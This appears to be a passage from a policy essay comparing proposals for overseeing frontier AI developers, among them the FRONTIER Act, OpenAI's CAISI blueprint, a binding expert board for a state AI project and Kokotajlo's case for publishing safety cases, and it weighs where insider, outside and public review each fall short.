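The bill has made little visible progress. As of early September, LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) listed nothing after 23 July, when the House referred the bill to two committees. *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act* (Kelley, 2026) reported that one of its sponsors wanted a committee to take it up that month. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reported that none of the 11 had reached the House floor by 17 September. Republican senators blocked attempts to fast-track two other AI safety bills (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026, *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*). If Congress does not pass the FRONTIER Act before its term ends in early January, the sponsors will have to start again. Leicht thought the bill's language might do better inside an unpublished Senate draft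 by John Thune and Amy Klobuchar.

### OpenAI's blueprint and a state project

OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (June 2026) is a policy proposal rather than a bill. Under it, the government's testing body, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), would evaluate the most capable models before release and recommend safeguards. It could not block a release. Developers would publish CAISI's findings and their own response. Outside auditors would check each large developer every year, and federal law would replace state laws on the same risks.

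Like the DNFSB, CAISI could thus get a public answer to its recommendations but could not enforce them. The Institute for Security and Technology, a think tank, also points out that a developer may release its model anyway if CAISI misses its deadline, so the requirement depends on CAISI having enough staff to meet that deadline. Understaffing at CAISI would therefore benefit developers, much as the DNFSB's empty seats benefit the Energy Department.

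The institute also fears that Congress will cancel state laws before anyone has worked out how to measure the risks. OpenAI partly answers this in its blueprint, which would give CAISI new duties gradually, with the staff and money for them, and would replace state laws only once the federal framework was in place. But the framework could be formally in place long before it works. The FRONTIER Act would also override state laws, according to the Office of Rep. Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026), and could leave the same gap, because companies would have up to a year to hire a verification organisation after the department licensed the first one.

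Anthropic's rival plan, published eight days after OpenAI's, would let the government block or reverse the release of models that failed its tests.

Hastings-Woodhouse proposes the strongest oversight, though only for a project run by the state. She suggests a board of experts modelled on the DNFSB but with binding power, and a special inspector general with technical expertise to audit the project. Before the project trained a model, used it internally or gave it wider permissions, its engineers would have to present evidence that the step was safe. The project could continue only if a supermajority of the board agreed.

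A board like that could have stopped the NNSA from exempting the underground laboratory from fire rules. But it would have no protection if its engineers gave it false evidence. A more basic objection is that nobody can yet make a complete safety argument for systems much more advanced than today's, so the board might have to stop the project. Hastings-Woodhouse accepts this and concludes that pauses will probably be necessary.

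### Opening the evidence to the public

Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project thinks that no small group of cleared people is enough, however well it is chosen. He expects a few company leaders and White House officials to judge whether the most powerful systems are safe, with too little outside expertise and a strong incentive to conclude that they are. He wants companies to publish what their best internal models can do, along with a "safety case", a written argument for why the models do not endanger the public. Companies would keep the models' weights secret but let at least ten thousand outside researchers test the models under heavy monitoring, and employees could criticise the safety case publicly without asking permission.

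Kokotajlo used to believe that openness would speed up a dangerous race. He changed his mind because he now thinks rivals will race about as hard as they can anyway. He also expects China's government to learn most of what matters through spying, as he says the Soviet Union did with the Manhattan Project. He is not confident in these views, and is even less confident in the specific policies he proposes.

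His answer on spying is only partly convincing. Spies may miss things, and publishing a result means they don't have to look for it. Access for ten thousand researchers would also give rivals more chances to copy a model by training on its answers, as DeepSeek allegedly did with ChatGPT. Brundage and colleagues add that many important details are rightly confidential and need experts to interpret them. That is a good reason to have auditors as well, but it does not justify keeping the safety case from the public.

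No cleared overseer works like this, though the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board came closest when it used to post its inspectors' reports online. Publication would have addressed the problem that Senators Ron Wyden and Mark Udall faced in 2011, when they knew how the government was interpreting the Patriot Act but could not tell voters. It would not have exposed the sailors on the USS *Hampton* who faked their reactor's records. Outside researchers can test a model, but they cannot tell whether the logs behind a company's safety case were falsified unless somebody inspects them.

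### What the disagreement turns on

The first disagreement is about whether people inside a company can stay independent. Gomez and colleagues think a direct line to the board can protect them, while supporters of outside audits doubt it. The evidence does not clearly favour outsiders. Brenner got two bad practices changed while working for the NSA. METR, an outside body, softened the tone of its report on OpenAI after the company commented. An overseer's independence seems to depend more on who can end her access or career, and how easily, than on who employs her.

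People also disagree about whether to trust the state. Those who mainly fear that officials will do nothing want inspectors with binding powers, while those who fear that officials will abuse what they learn prefer private inspectors or publication. The FRONTIER Act is meant to satisfy both groups. The Secretary would have to justify an emergency order in writing and defend it at a hearing, and the company could challenge it in court. But the Pentagon acted against Anthropic under procurement laws that the bill's limits on emergency orders would not affect. Private inspectors would not be fully insulated from the state either, since the Commerce Department would decide who got a licence.

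The third disagreement, over how much secrecy security requires, may be narrower than it looks. Even Kokotajlo would keep the weights secret, and Brundage and colleagues want auditors to publish their conclusions. They differ over whether to publish other material, especially evidence about how a company does its research. Overseers' good record on leaks is a reason to show this evidence to more cleared people, but it is little evidence of what would happen if everyone could see it. Kokotajlo could perhaps accept keeping research methods secret if a company can make a convincing safety case without describing how it trained the model.
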